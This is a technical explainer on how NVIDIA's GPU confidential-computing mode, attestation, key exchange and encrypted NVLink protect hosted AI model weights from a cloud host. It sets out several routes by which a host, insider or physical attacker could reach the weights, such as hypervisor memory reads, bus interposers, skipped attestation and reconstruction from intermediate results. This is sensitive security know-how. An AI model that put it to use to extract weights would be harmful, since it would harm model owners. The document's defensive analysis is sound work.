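# Confidential GPU computing as protection for hosted model weights against the cloud host

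## How a cloud host can reach the weights it serves, and what confidential computing promises

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them, and the largest have a few trillion. The weights and the architecture (how the model's layers fit together) make up the model. Anyone who has a copy of the model can run it on their own machines without the developer's permission or monitoring.

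Many developers serve their models from data centres they do not own. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which puts copies of the weights on those companies' machines. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to hide a running machine's contents from its owner. Intel and AMD build such features into server processors. NVIDIA, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in AI, added a confidential-computing mode, or CC mode, with its H100 chip and opened it to early users in July 2023.

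*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, distinguishes three parties in a hosted deployment. The model owner holds the rights to the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The data owner is the user, who sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider, or host, owns and runs the machines. The host may only rent out servers, on which the model owner builds a service, or it may sell access to the model through its own interface, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI.

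### The ordinary path of a weight file

Suppose a developer rents a GPU server with no confidential computing features. The weights start out as an encrypted file in the host's storage service. A storage administrator can copy the file but can't read it without the key. Customers often keep the key in the host's own key-management service, so the host holds both the file and the key. A thief who gets only the file can still store it and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

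The file then travels over the data-centre network to a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that may share a physical server with several others. The connection has its own encryption, so an engineer who taps the cable learns little. That protection ends inside the VM, where the serving software decrypts the file and puts the unencrypted weights in the server's main memory.

From here on the host no longer needs a key. The hypervisor is the program that creates the VMs on a server and divides the memory among them, and on an ordinary server it can read all of that memory. The host's operating system can too, as can an administrator who controls either one. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' VMs without any restriction.

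A cloud host can read the memory of a running VM without breaking into it, and Google Cloud offers a security service that does this. The service, VM Threat Detection, looks for malware and cryptocurrency miners. Its hypervisor scans the memory of each enrolled VM right after creation and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the VM or running any software inside it. The service also clones the VM's disks at least daily and scans the clones. None of this is evidence that anyone at Google reads customers' weights. Automated systems process the data, and customers can turn the service off. Google lists customer-held encryption keys as an obstacle to scanning disks, but not to scanning memory. The memory scan fails on Google's Confidential VMs because their memory is unreadable from outside.

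A second way into the same server bypasses the hypervisor. Data-centre motherboards carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own memory and network connection, which staff use to repair and update machines remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that a technician who logs in to it gets a virtual screen and keyboard on the main processor, control of power and firmware, and access to the GPUs.

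The weights still have to reach the GPU over a link called PCIe. A technician at the server can fit a bus analyser, a common debugging tool, to record everything that crosses this link. The same technician can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot to observe or alter memory traffic. The GPU then holds the weights in its own memory, which is much harder to tap by hand because it sits in the same package as the chip. But without CC mode the host doesn't need to tap it, because the hypervisor can read GPU memory too.

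Running a model means multiplying the user's input by its weights, and an ordinary processor cannot do useful arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the weights must be decrypted first. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would remove this need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI serving needs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, also assume that code and data must end up as plaintext in the GPU's memory. Encryption at rest therefore protects the weights only until the server opens the file, and encryption in transit protects them only as they cross the network. The weights stay decrypted in memory for as long as the model is being served.

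### What a trusted execution environment changes

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's working space that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. As ANSSI describes it, the processor reads data from main memory and decrypts it with a key unique to that workload, computes on the decrypted data inside the TEE, then encrypts the result before writing it back. The hypervisor never gets the key, so it can read only ciphertext from memory.

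A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside such an environment. Intel calls its technology TDX, and AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. The hypervisor still decides when the VM runs and how much memory it gets, but it can no longer read the data inside. Microsoft promises in its *Azure confidential virtual machines FAQ* that no host administrator, host service or hypervisor can directly view or modify the VM's memory or processor state. It also says it has no procedure for giving its employees access, even with the customer's authorisation.

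A confidential VM alone does not protect the GPU, which holds the weights while the model runs. CC mode extends the protection to the GPU by blocking the host from a region of GPU memory and encrypting what crosses the PCIe link. CC mode in turn depends on the confidential VM, which, as Gu and colleagues point out, holds all the sensitive code and data before passing them to the GPU and has full power to configure it. An attacker who breaks into the VM therefore defeats the GPU's protection as well.

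The trusted computing base is everything that must work as claimed for a protection to hold. For an ordinary cloud VM, it includes the hardware, the host's operating system and hypervisor, and the customer's own software. Confidential computing aims to remove the host's software from this base, leaving the processors, their firmware, and whatever runs inside the confidential VM. This shifts the weight owner's trust mostly from the cloud company to the chipmakers. Microsoft describes its own service this way, with trust rooted in the hardware manufacturer so that even Microsoft's operators cannot change the hardware configuration. The arrangement assumes that the host and the manufacturer do not collude.

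A dishonest host could start an ordinary VM and label it confidential, so a remote owner uses attestation to check that these protections are switched on. The hardware produces a signed statement of what it is and what software it has loaded, and the owner checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate. The statement identifies the software by measurements, which are cryptographic hashes that change if the code changes. The owner should release the key to the weights only after that check.

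Skipping the check forfeits much of the benefit. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that defines these terms, ties the security benefit to how deeply a customer integrates the technology and rejects the idea of a single on/off control. A developer who only ticks the "confidential VM" box has made casual snooping harder but still relies on the host's word that the protection is in place.

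### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

Cloud companies mostly advertise confidential AI as a way to protect users' privacy, with medical records or bank data as the usual examples. Keeping weights secret is a separate goal, and in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's view, a system can achieve either goal without the other.

A service that claims to run "confidential inference" may or may not keep its weights out of the host's reach. If users encrypt their prompts so that only the TEE can open them, but the host keeps the key to the weights, the prompts are private but the host can copy the model. In another service, the host might decrypt incoming prompts before forwarding them into a TEE whose weights it cannot read. This protects the model from the host but exposes users' conversations to it.

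Protecting the weights depends mainly on who controls the key. The model owner encrypts the file before uploading it and must get the key into the TEE without the host obtaining it on the way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key is stored in the host's own key service, the host could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights itself, however good the TEE. ANSSI rejects a popular partial solution, "bring your own key", in which the customer generates the key and then deposits it with the cloud. The customer must still trust the cloud to use the key properly.

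Controlling the key is necessary but not enough. Software inside the TEE handles the weights unencrypted, and if the host wrote or built that software, it could have added a routine that sends them out. The owner therefore needs to inspect the code and confirm that the TEE is running that same code.

### Three adversaries inside the host

"The host" can mean several adversaries with different levels of access. ANSSI separates a malicious administrator from an attacker with physical access to the server. For model weights, the cloud company itself is worth treating as a third adversary.

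An attacker with software privileges, who may be a rogue administrator or an outsider using an administrator's stolen account, doesn't need physical access to the hardware. Gu and colleagues assume that such an attacker controls the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, can reach the GPU through the management controller, and can install different GPU firmware or move a GPU from one VM to another.

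An insider with physical access can attach probes to the memory and PCIe buses, swap parts or remove a GPU. They have to find the right server and work on it without being detected by colleagues, cameras or access logs.

The cloud company itself doesn't have this trouble, because it employs both kinds of insider, runs the cameras, keeps the logs and can take as long as it likes. In a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that a corporate espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with an executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding Claude's weights, and could alter access records or direct a newly started copy of the model to a machine it chose. Anthropic's safety policy at the time listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would withstand, and Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating that policy.

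An Anthropic employee replied that this threat fell outside the policy's scope, and doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Another critic called the idea absurd because it would be a felony and the damage to Microsoft's market value would outweigh any gain. Habryka mostly agreed that it was unlikely. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as proof that large firms sometimes take such risks. That figure is one person's intuition, so it is weak evidence. The disagreement was largely about motive and the odds of getting caught.

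Part of the disagreement was about whether the host is able to reach customer data. One commenter argued that Amazon's Nitro servers have no mechanism that lets any employee, however senior, do so, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. This is a serious answer to the threat from individual employees, but a weaker one to the threat from the company itself, which designed the restriction and could build a server without it. Habryka replied that the long history of hardware exploits shows what a team with unlimited access to a machine can do.

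The threat of prosecution and scandal discourages a cloud host from stealing weights voluntarily, but it does little to restrain a host whose own government compels it to take them. The technical means are the same in both cases, because the host's administrators and technicians would carry out the order.

### What the vendors undertake to stop

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA designed CC mode with the aim that the host cannot read or alter code and data, and that interposers on buses such as PCIe and main memory reveal nothing. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gives the same lists, so NVIDIA's formal position did not change between the H100 and its successor generation, Blackwell. A later NVIDIA design guide, *Trust & Threat Model*, is more cautious. The vendors' positions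 on the three adversaries are as follows.

| Attack | Who could mount it | Vendors' position |
|---|---|---|
| Reading VM or GPU memory through the hypervisor, host operating system or management controller | Software insider, company | In scope |
| Loading outdated firmware with known flaws, or replaying recorded traffic | Software insider, company | In scope |
| Inferring secrets from timing or access patterns (side channels) | Software insider, company | Partly in scope in NVIDIA's white paper; not covered in its design guide |
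| Interposer on PCIe or main memory | Physical insider, company | In scope in the white paper; the design guide excludes physical attack |
| Opening the chip package to probe inside | Physical insider, company | Out of scope |
| Switching the service off | All three | Out of scope |

The row on interposers matters most for a host that owns the building. NVIDIA's two documents conflict on this point, and ANSSI supports the narrower one, writing that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. Part of the problem is that NVIDIA's broader promise covers the server's memory modules, which belong to the CPU's side of the machine and rely on encryption from Intel or AMD. An interposer there attacks that encryption, but it also has consequences for the GPU, which a later section covers.

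*Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) compares the published threat models of Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV and finds that both exclude architectural side channels and denial of service against the VM. Only TDX covers cold-boot attacks, in which someone reads the data that lingers in memory chips after power-off.

Opening the GPU package takes far more effort. Gu and colleagues describe modern GPUs as dense, multi-layered assemblies in which trying to reach the memory has a high chance of destroying the chip. That risk deters a lone technician, but a cloud company with thousands of GPUs can afford to ruin some.

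Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, but this does little to weaken the secrecy of the model owner's weights. A host can cause an outage by cutting the power, blocking the network or refusing to start the VM. This does not give it the weights, because the keys that protect the VM's and the GPU's memory are lost when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

All of these protections assume that the chipmaker's signing keys are safe. ANSSI notes that vendors also exclude from their threat models attacks by the manufacturer or its supply chain, including attackers with the power to coerce suppliers. A government that could compel Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to surrender keys could make a fake machine pass attestation without needing the cloud company to break any of the protections.

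The industry's standard is partly economic. Under the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the aim is to make access by a platform's operator so difficult that it is no longer an economically or logically viable attack. That may be enough protection for a hospital's database, but a leading model's weights can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and some of the companies most likely to pay for that advantage are cloud providers. The research organisation RAND went further in its 2024 study of weight security, calling for TEEs with protection against physical attack for models that state-backed thieves might target. The vendors' own documents conflict about that protection.

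ANSSI recommends that customers use confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence, but finds them inadequate against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It concludes that customers worried about such an attack should find a provider they trust or run and guard their own hardware.

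## How CC mode isolates weights on a single GPU

In its simplest form, CC mode gives one confidential VM sole use of one GPU. The VM runs the model owner's serving software and NVIDIA's driver, which other software uses to control the GPU. The host controls the rest of the machine, including the PCIe link between the VM and the GPU. Before any weights cross that link, the GPU must start from genuine firmware, establish encryption keys with the driver and block the host from accessing its memory.

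NVIDIA has published little about how the GPU isolates weights in CC mode. When a developer asked on the company's forum how two components named in the driver's source code work, the reply was that the names are internal and that NVIDIA does not document them further (*About CE and SEC2*). Most of the public detail comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who reconstructed the design from outside.

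NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver components that run inside the operating system's kernel, so the researchers added code there to record the messages going to the GPU. NVIDIA distributes CUDA, the software layer that AI programs use to run work on its GPUs, only in compiled form. But CUDA calls a common encryption library, OpenSSL, so they replaced that library with a modified copy that recorded each call. They then compared both sets of records with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its white papers but written in abstract legal language. They ran all their tests on H100s, one GPU at a time, on a server with AMD SEV-SNP processors. Their account of what happens inside the chip is partly inference, and it is less certain for Blackwell.

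### Starting from signed firmware

The host switches CC mode on. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the hypervisor can change it directly or through the server's management controller. A new setting takes effect only after the host resets the GPU. The adversary therefore controls the setting, but the GPU's attestation report records the current mode, so a model owner who checks the report will notice if CC mode is off. The report also shows if the GPU is in a third setting, a developer mode that uses the same encrypted data paths but turns the performance counters back on. These counters measure the GPU's activity, and an attacker could use them to infer what it is computing.

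In their presentation *Hopper Confidential Computing*, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), engineers at NVIDIA and Microsoft, explain that after the reset, the firmware erases the GPU's memory and internal state, including any keys from an earlier session. It then sets up the firewall before enabling PCIe, so the host can never use the link without the firewall in place. Nertney adds that a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory until the erasure has finished, to stop cold-boot attacks.

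This isolation relies on firmware, so the GPU has to verify that the firmware is NVIDIA's. The check starts with the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), one of several small control processors in the H100 that are separate from the units that do the arithmetic. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP boots from read-only memory built into the chip and verifies the firmware that comes next. Some servers have an extra security chip outside the GPU that checks the FSP's own firmware.

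The next processor to start is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. Its firmware comes packaged with the driver, and the driver loads it into ordinary, unprotected memory, where the host could tamper with it. Gu and colleagues traced how the GPU guards against this:

1. The driver sends the FSP the memory address of a first piece of GSP firmware, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
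2. The FSP copies that piece into the GPU and verifies the signature. Copying before checking matters, because the host could otherwise swap the file after the check.
3. The verified piece sets aside GPU memory, copies in the main GSP program and checks that too.
4. The GSP starts running the main program.

A host that alters either file can prevent the GPU from starting, but it can't get its own code to run there. However, an old firmware release with a known flaw also carries a valid NVIDIA signature, so the model owner has to rely on attestation to detect it.

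NVIDIA has encrypted its GPU firmware since the T4, a chip two generations older than the H100, so that attackers can't easily search it for vulnerabilities. The encryption also prevents independent reviewers from inspecting the firmware. Gu and colleagues also could not observe how the GSP hands over to SEC2, another security processor, because the exchange takes place inside the chip. In a talk, NVIDIA said that the FSP sets up CC mode and produces attestation reports, but its patents assign these jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that the discrepancy doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted computing base.

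### Agreeing on keys across a link the host controls

The GPU is now running genuine firmware, but the driver can reach it only over PCIe, where the host can record or tamper with the traffic. The GPU also can't fetch data directly from the VM's private memory, because the CPU blocks outside devices from accessing it. The driver and the GPU therefore need a shared secret that the host can't learn, even though the host carries every message between them.

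The driver and the GSP establish a shared secret through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for hardware components to identify themselves and set up encrypted sessions. SPDM here uses a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, and the GSP picks a secret number *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, so both arrive at *g^(ab)* mod *p*. An eavesdropper who sees both messages has no feasible way to compute this result.

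This exchange alone doesn't authenticate the GPU to the driver. A host could pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, agree on a separate secret with each, and read everything that passed between them. Attestation guards against this. The GPU signs an attestation report with a key that traces back to a secret burned into the chip at the factory, and the driver fetches that report during session setup. The driver also rejects all work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software sets this mark after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's trusted-computing software (NVIDIA, 2025), so a careless operator can skip the check.

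The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Six protect traffic to and from the GSP, and six protect data and commands sent to SEC2. The other 32 are for the copy engines, the hardware units that move data into and out of GPU memory. An H100 has eight logical copy engines with four keys each. Two of the four are for ordinary programs such as an AI model server, one for each direction, and the other two do the same for the operating system's kernel. Because each direction has its own key, the host can't send the GPU's output back to it as new input.

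The keys last only as long as the session. The driver can load only once each time the GPU starts. After the driver exits, the GPU stays locked until the next reset, which erases its memory and keys. So the host can't shut down the VM, load its own driver and negotiate new keys with a GPU that still holds the weights.

### The firewall and the protected region

On an ordinary server, the host controls the GPU through base address registers (BARs), which are windows in the computer's address space that map to parts of the GPU. BAR0 maps to the control registers, which hold settings and status information, and other BARs map to GPU memory. An administrator can read and write through all of them.

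CC mode closes the host's windows onto the protected region of memory and hides most of the registers. A few registers must stay visible so the host can still manage the card. NVIDIA does not publish which ones, so Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte BAR0 window of an H100, four bytes at a time. They ran it once with CC mode off and once with it on, making about 4.2 million reads each time.

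| What the read returned | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Turning on CC mode cut the number of control register fields that return a real value from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, a reduction of more than 99%. This count measures the firewall's effect better than the figure Gu and colleagues give in their conference slides, where they describe the firewall as hiding 99.78% of the control registers. Their description is too strong because four-fifths of the fields returned errors even with CC mode off. A field that returns zero could also be either a hidden register or an empty address.

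Outside researchers don't know what most of the remaining 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues have called on NVIDIA to explain why they need to be visible. None of this suggests a way to reach the weights. But the program only read the registers, so the scan didn't test which ones the host can write to, and write access could be more dangerous than read access.

CC mode also closes some less obvious routes to the weights. It gives the management controller only basic information about the card's health, and it disables the performance counters and JTAG, a standard connection for debugging chips.

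Most of the GPU's memory is in the protected region. The firewall stops the host and neighbouring GPUs from reading that region. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that a small part of the memory stays outside it to hold encrypted commands and encrypted data arriving from other GPUs.

CC mode also restricts the GPU's own hardware, so that a program on the GPU cannot copy unencrypted weights into the unprotected part of memory, where the host could read them. Once a compute engine, the hardware that does the arithmetic, has used the protected region, any access it attempts outside that region causes a fault. The copy engines can move data out, but only after encrypting it with a session key, so the weights can leave the GPU only in a form that the confidential VM can decrypt.

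### Following one block of weights

The serving software fetches the encrypted weight file from storage. Once the model owner has checked the attestation and sent the decryption key to the VM, the software can load a layer of the model. It decrypts the layer's weights with the owner's key and keeps them in the VM's private memory, which the CPU encrypts.

The GPU can't read this private memory, so the driver's code in the VM encrypts the block again with a copy engine's session key. It uses AES-GCM, a standard encryption method. AES-GCM takes a 256-bit key, the data and a 96-bit number called an initialisation vector (IV), and produces the ciphertext and a short authentication tag. The receiver recalculates the tag to confirm that nobody has changed the block.

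The IV changes with every message, so two identical blocks of weights produce different ciphertexts. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that changing the IV also protects against replay attacks. The driver and the GPU each keep a count that they advance after every message. If the host records a block and sends it again later, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the next IV, and the tag doesn't match.

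AES-GCM becomes unsafe if a sender uses the same key and IV for two different messages, since an eavesdropper can then learn how the two differ. NVIDIA's system is designed to prevent this by stopping transfers when the IVs run out. The usual remedy is to change keys during the session, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release did not yet support this on the Blackwell B200, so a long-running server there would have to restart its VM to get new keys. NVIDIA warns about the same limitation in a multi-GPU mode for Hopper, the H100's generation. An attacker with administrator or physical access could also collect large amounts of ciphertext under one key and try to break the encryption.

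The driver places the encrypted block and its tag in the staging buffer, memory that the VM has deliberately made accessible from outside. The host can copy, alter or delete anything there. A copy gives it only ciphertext, an altered block fails the tag check, and a deleted block delays loading the model.

A copy engine on the GPU then fetches the block over PCIe. A bus analyser on the link would record the same ciphertext that the host can see in the staging buffer. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to the protected region. The GPU reads the weights there as plaintext each time it processes a user's request, and the server doesn't have to resend them over PCIe as long as they stay in GPU memory. The copy engine encrypts answers and sends them back by the same route, and the driver decrypts them inside the VM.

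The GPU also needs commands telling it what to do with the weights, and a host that could forge them might interfere with the computation. The driver therefore signs its opening commands, and SEC2 verifies the signatures before running the commands. These set up 16 pairs of channels through which the driver sends encrypted instructions for managing memory. The channels' control structures are stored inside the protected region. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it, so it sends some status signals back unprotected. A later section covers the consequences.

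Outsiders have had the most trouble checking how model weights are copied to the GPU, and the account of the copy itself comes from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU and rated the security of each. They rated only CUDA's traffic, which includes model weights, as unknown. They saw CUDA's driver request the copy-engine keys and call the encryption functions, but they had to infer the rest from what a secure design would need.

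Yin and Wang (2026) provide good independent evidence that the CPU encrypts data moving between the VM and the GPU in CC mode. *The Serialized Bridge*, their study of AI serving on Blackwell GPUs, examined what slows these transfers. When they stopped the VM's encryption library from using the processor instructions that speed up AES, two-way transfers fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. The change would have had little effect if the data had been crossing unencrypted. The result doesn't rule out a plaintext copy somewhere else. A more direct test would be to load known weights and search all the shared memory for them.

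NVIDIA plans to replace the staging buffer on Blackwell. With a compatible CPU, the GPU would read the VM's memory directly, and hardware at each end of the PCIe link would encrypt the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this as a future option in August 2025. In May 2026, Yin and Wang still measured the staging buffer and left direct access for later work.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

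Published accounts disagree about whether data-centre Blackwell chips encrypt the weights in GPU memory. These chips and the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor inside the same package. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in GPU memory, says that HBM in both generations holds plaintext protected by access controls. Yin and Wang say the same of the B300, a later Blackwell chip. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which compares the cost of running models in different TEEs, reports that the B100, also a Blackwell chip, added memory encryption that the H100 lacked.

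None of these papers settles the question for Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* could not test the claim because no cloud offered a B100 with CC mode enabled when the paper appeared. Yin and Wang cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only H100s. They also cite their own finding that the B300 multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in CC mode, which would be surprising if decrypting every weight slowed it noticeably. But speed is weak evidence either way, because dedicated hardware can encrypt memory with very little slowdown. Yin and Wang also found near-normal speed on the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell card, which NVIDIA says does encrypt its memory.

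NVIDIA says it doesn't encrypt the H100's HBM because common physical tools such as interposers can't get at memory inside the package. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that hardware firewalls protect this memory and let the GPU process data at full speed. *CloakLM* also cites speed, predicting that encryption would slow each read too much because the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model. The RTX PRO 6000's near-normal speed casts some doubt on that prediction.

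NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe CC mode separately for Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000. They state that traffic between the GPU and "external video memory DRAM" is encrypted only in the description of the RTX PRO 6000. That card's GDDR7 memory sits on the circuit board, outside the GPU's package. An attacker could reach its wiring much more easily than HBM's, so NVIDIA had a reason to encrypt traffic to GDDR7 but not to HBM.

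NVIDIA presents encryption of the NVLink connections between GPUs as a feature of CC mode on the B200 and B300, both in Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper and in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a blog post promoting confidential computing on Blackwell. Neither mentions HBM encryption, which NVIDIA would probably have advertised if the chips had it.

The white paper refers to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could be misread to mean that HBM is encrypted. Nertney used nearly the same words in 2023 about the H100, whose HBM is unencrypted, so the phrase can't be evidence that Blackwell added HBM encryption.

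| GPU | Where its memory sits | NVIDIA's description | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM inside the package | Firewall, no encryption | Plaintext |
| B200, B300 | HBM inside the package | NVLink encryption, with no mention of HBM encryption | Almost certainly plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | GDDR7 on the circuit board | Encrypted traffic between GPU and memory | Encrypted |

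NVIDIA has been vaguer about Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Vera Rubin protects GPU memory but doesn't specify whether it uses encryption or a firewall.

Encrypting the GPU's memory would probably make little difference against an attacker who has only software access, because the firewall stops the host's requests before they reach the memory. If the firewall failed, encryption might still not help much, since hardware that decrypts memory automatically could also decrypt it for the attacker.

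The difference in memory encryption matters more to an attacker with physical access to the GPU. A probe on the memory wiring of an RTX PRO 6000 picks up ciphertext. On an H100, a probe on the equivalent connections would pick up unencrypted weights, but those connections run inside the package. The attacker would have to open the package without destroying the chip or losing the memory's contents, which fade soon after the power goes off.

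Moving the GPU to another machine doesn't expose the weights, because the GPU's firmware erases its memory before opening the PCIe link. But someone who obtained NVIDIA's signing keys could in principle write firmware that skips the erasure, reset the GPU without cutting its power, and read whatever weights remained. They would be unreadable if the GPU encrypted its HBM with a key that it discarded at every reset.

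## Protecting a model spread over many GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so they run on several, which exchange data many times for every word of output. The host could also read or redirect that data on the links between the GPUs, so CC mode can protect the weights of these models only if it also protects those links.

### How many GPUs a model needs

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so this example assumes models of one trillion and three trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the weights alone take up 1,000 GB and 3,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of a B200 as 183 GB, and Yin and Wang observed about 287 GB on each B300.

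| GPU | Memory in an eight-GPU server | GPUs needed for 1 trillion weights | GPUs needed for 3 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 13 | 38 |
| B200 | 1,464 GB | 6 | 17 |
| B300 | about 2,290 GB | 4 | 11 |

Storing each weight in half a byte roughly halves these numbers, but the larger model would still need six B300s. A real service needs more GPUs, because they also have to hold working data for every conversation in progress. CC mode itself uses only about 0.7 GB of memory on a B200.

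GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, through chips called NVSwitches. They usually split a model in one of two ways. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer. Expert parallelism, used for models built from many specialised subnetworks, gives each GPU a different set of them. In both cases the weights mostly stay in place and the GPUs send each other intermediate results. A tap on NVLink would therefore capture few weights directly, unless the serving software copies weights between GPUs.

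A thief who recorded, over enough prompts, the intermediate results entering and leaving each block of layers could still train a copy of the model one block at a time. That should be much easier than imitating the model from its answers alone. This is an inference from how the GPUs divide the work, not a demonstrated attack.

### One GPU per VM

The single-GPU mode is enough for a model of up to about 250 billion one-byte weights on a B300. A developer could split a larger model over several VMs with one GPU each, but the GPUs would have no NVLink connection. Yin and Wang found that with NVLink disabled, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol and moved about 10 megabytes per second. That is far too slow for GPUs that have to exchange results at every layer.

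### Protected PCIe on Hopper

For models spread over several H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitches that connect them. CC mode still encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink traffic to improve speed. According to NVIDIA's *580TRD1 Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers.

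The mode treats NVLink as private because no other customer has a GPU on the same switches. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so the model owner can check how both are configured before releasing the key. This reasonably defends against a host that has only software access, but it does not hide the data from someone who taps the wires.

A user on NVIDIA's forum asked whether a physical attack could expose NVLink data in this mode. The reply, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, said it could and called the design an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It gave three practical obstacles to such an attack. NVLink is proprietary, so an instrument that can decode it may be hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one. The modification might slow the link or corrupt data, which the customer could notice.

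A cloud company could overcome these obstacles more easily than a lone technician, because it has hardware engineers and spare servers to practise on, and it could pass off a degraded link as an ordinary fault. NVIDIA's promise about interposers doesn't clearly cover NVLink, since Nertney and Mandakolathur give only PCIe and main memory as examples.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed. A later section covers the remaining slowdown.

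Software support came after the chips. In the same thread, a user who had assigned eight GPUs to a confidential VM reported that NVLink did not show up, and was told that support for the B200 would come in a later release. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with version 590 of the driver.

A confidential VM on Blackwell can use part of a server, because the host can divide the GPUs into partitions, each of which forms a separate group on the shared switches. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the host could choose from 15 predefined partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. A model that requires six GPUs therefore needs the eight-GPU partition. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

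NVIDIA's software for confidential containers, which package an application to run in its own confidential VM, is more restrictive. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on a server to go to the same confidential VM. Yin and Wang ran two VMs side by side, so the limit seems to come from the software, not the hardware. It is no drawback for a developer who needs all eight GPUs, and it keeps other customers off the switches.

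| | One GPU per VM | Protected PCIe | Blackwell multi-GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one VM | 1 | 8 | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Data-centre GPUs | H100, H200, B200, B300 | H100, H200 | B200, B300 |
| NVLink traffic | None | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Who controls the switches | Not relevant | Model owner's VM | Host |
| Does attestation cover the switches? | Not relevant | Yes | No |

The last three rows show that Blackwell encrypts the traffic that Hopper leaves readable under Protected PCIe. However, the model owner can verify the switches on Hopper but not on Blackwell, where the host controls them.

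### What the B300 tests covered

Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, borrowed an eight-GPU B300 server and published what they describe as the first public measurements of confidential VMs on a shared NVLink network.

Their most complete test used two GPUs in one confidential VM. Each GPU could access the other, the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, and copies between the GPUs ran at 510 GB/s. An ordinary program's transfers between the VM and a GPU ran at 11 to 12 GB/s, about 45 times slower. The speed between the GPUs shows that they can work together on one model inside a confidential VM, which the single-GPU mode doesn't allow. The evidence that the data on the wire was encrypted is the driver's own status report, not the speed.

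They then started two confidential VMs at once, with two GPUs each. Each VM saw only its own GPUs, and neither could see the network cards that the host uses to manage the switches. This is evidence that the partitions work as intended when no one attacks them, but the researchers didn't try to break out of a partition or reprogram the switches to cross one.

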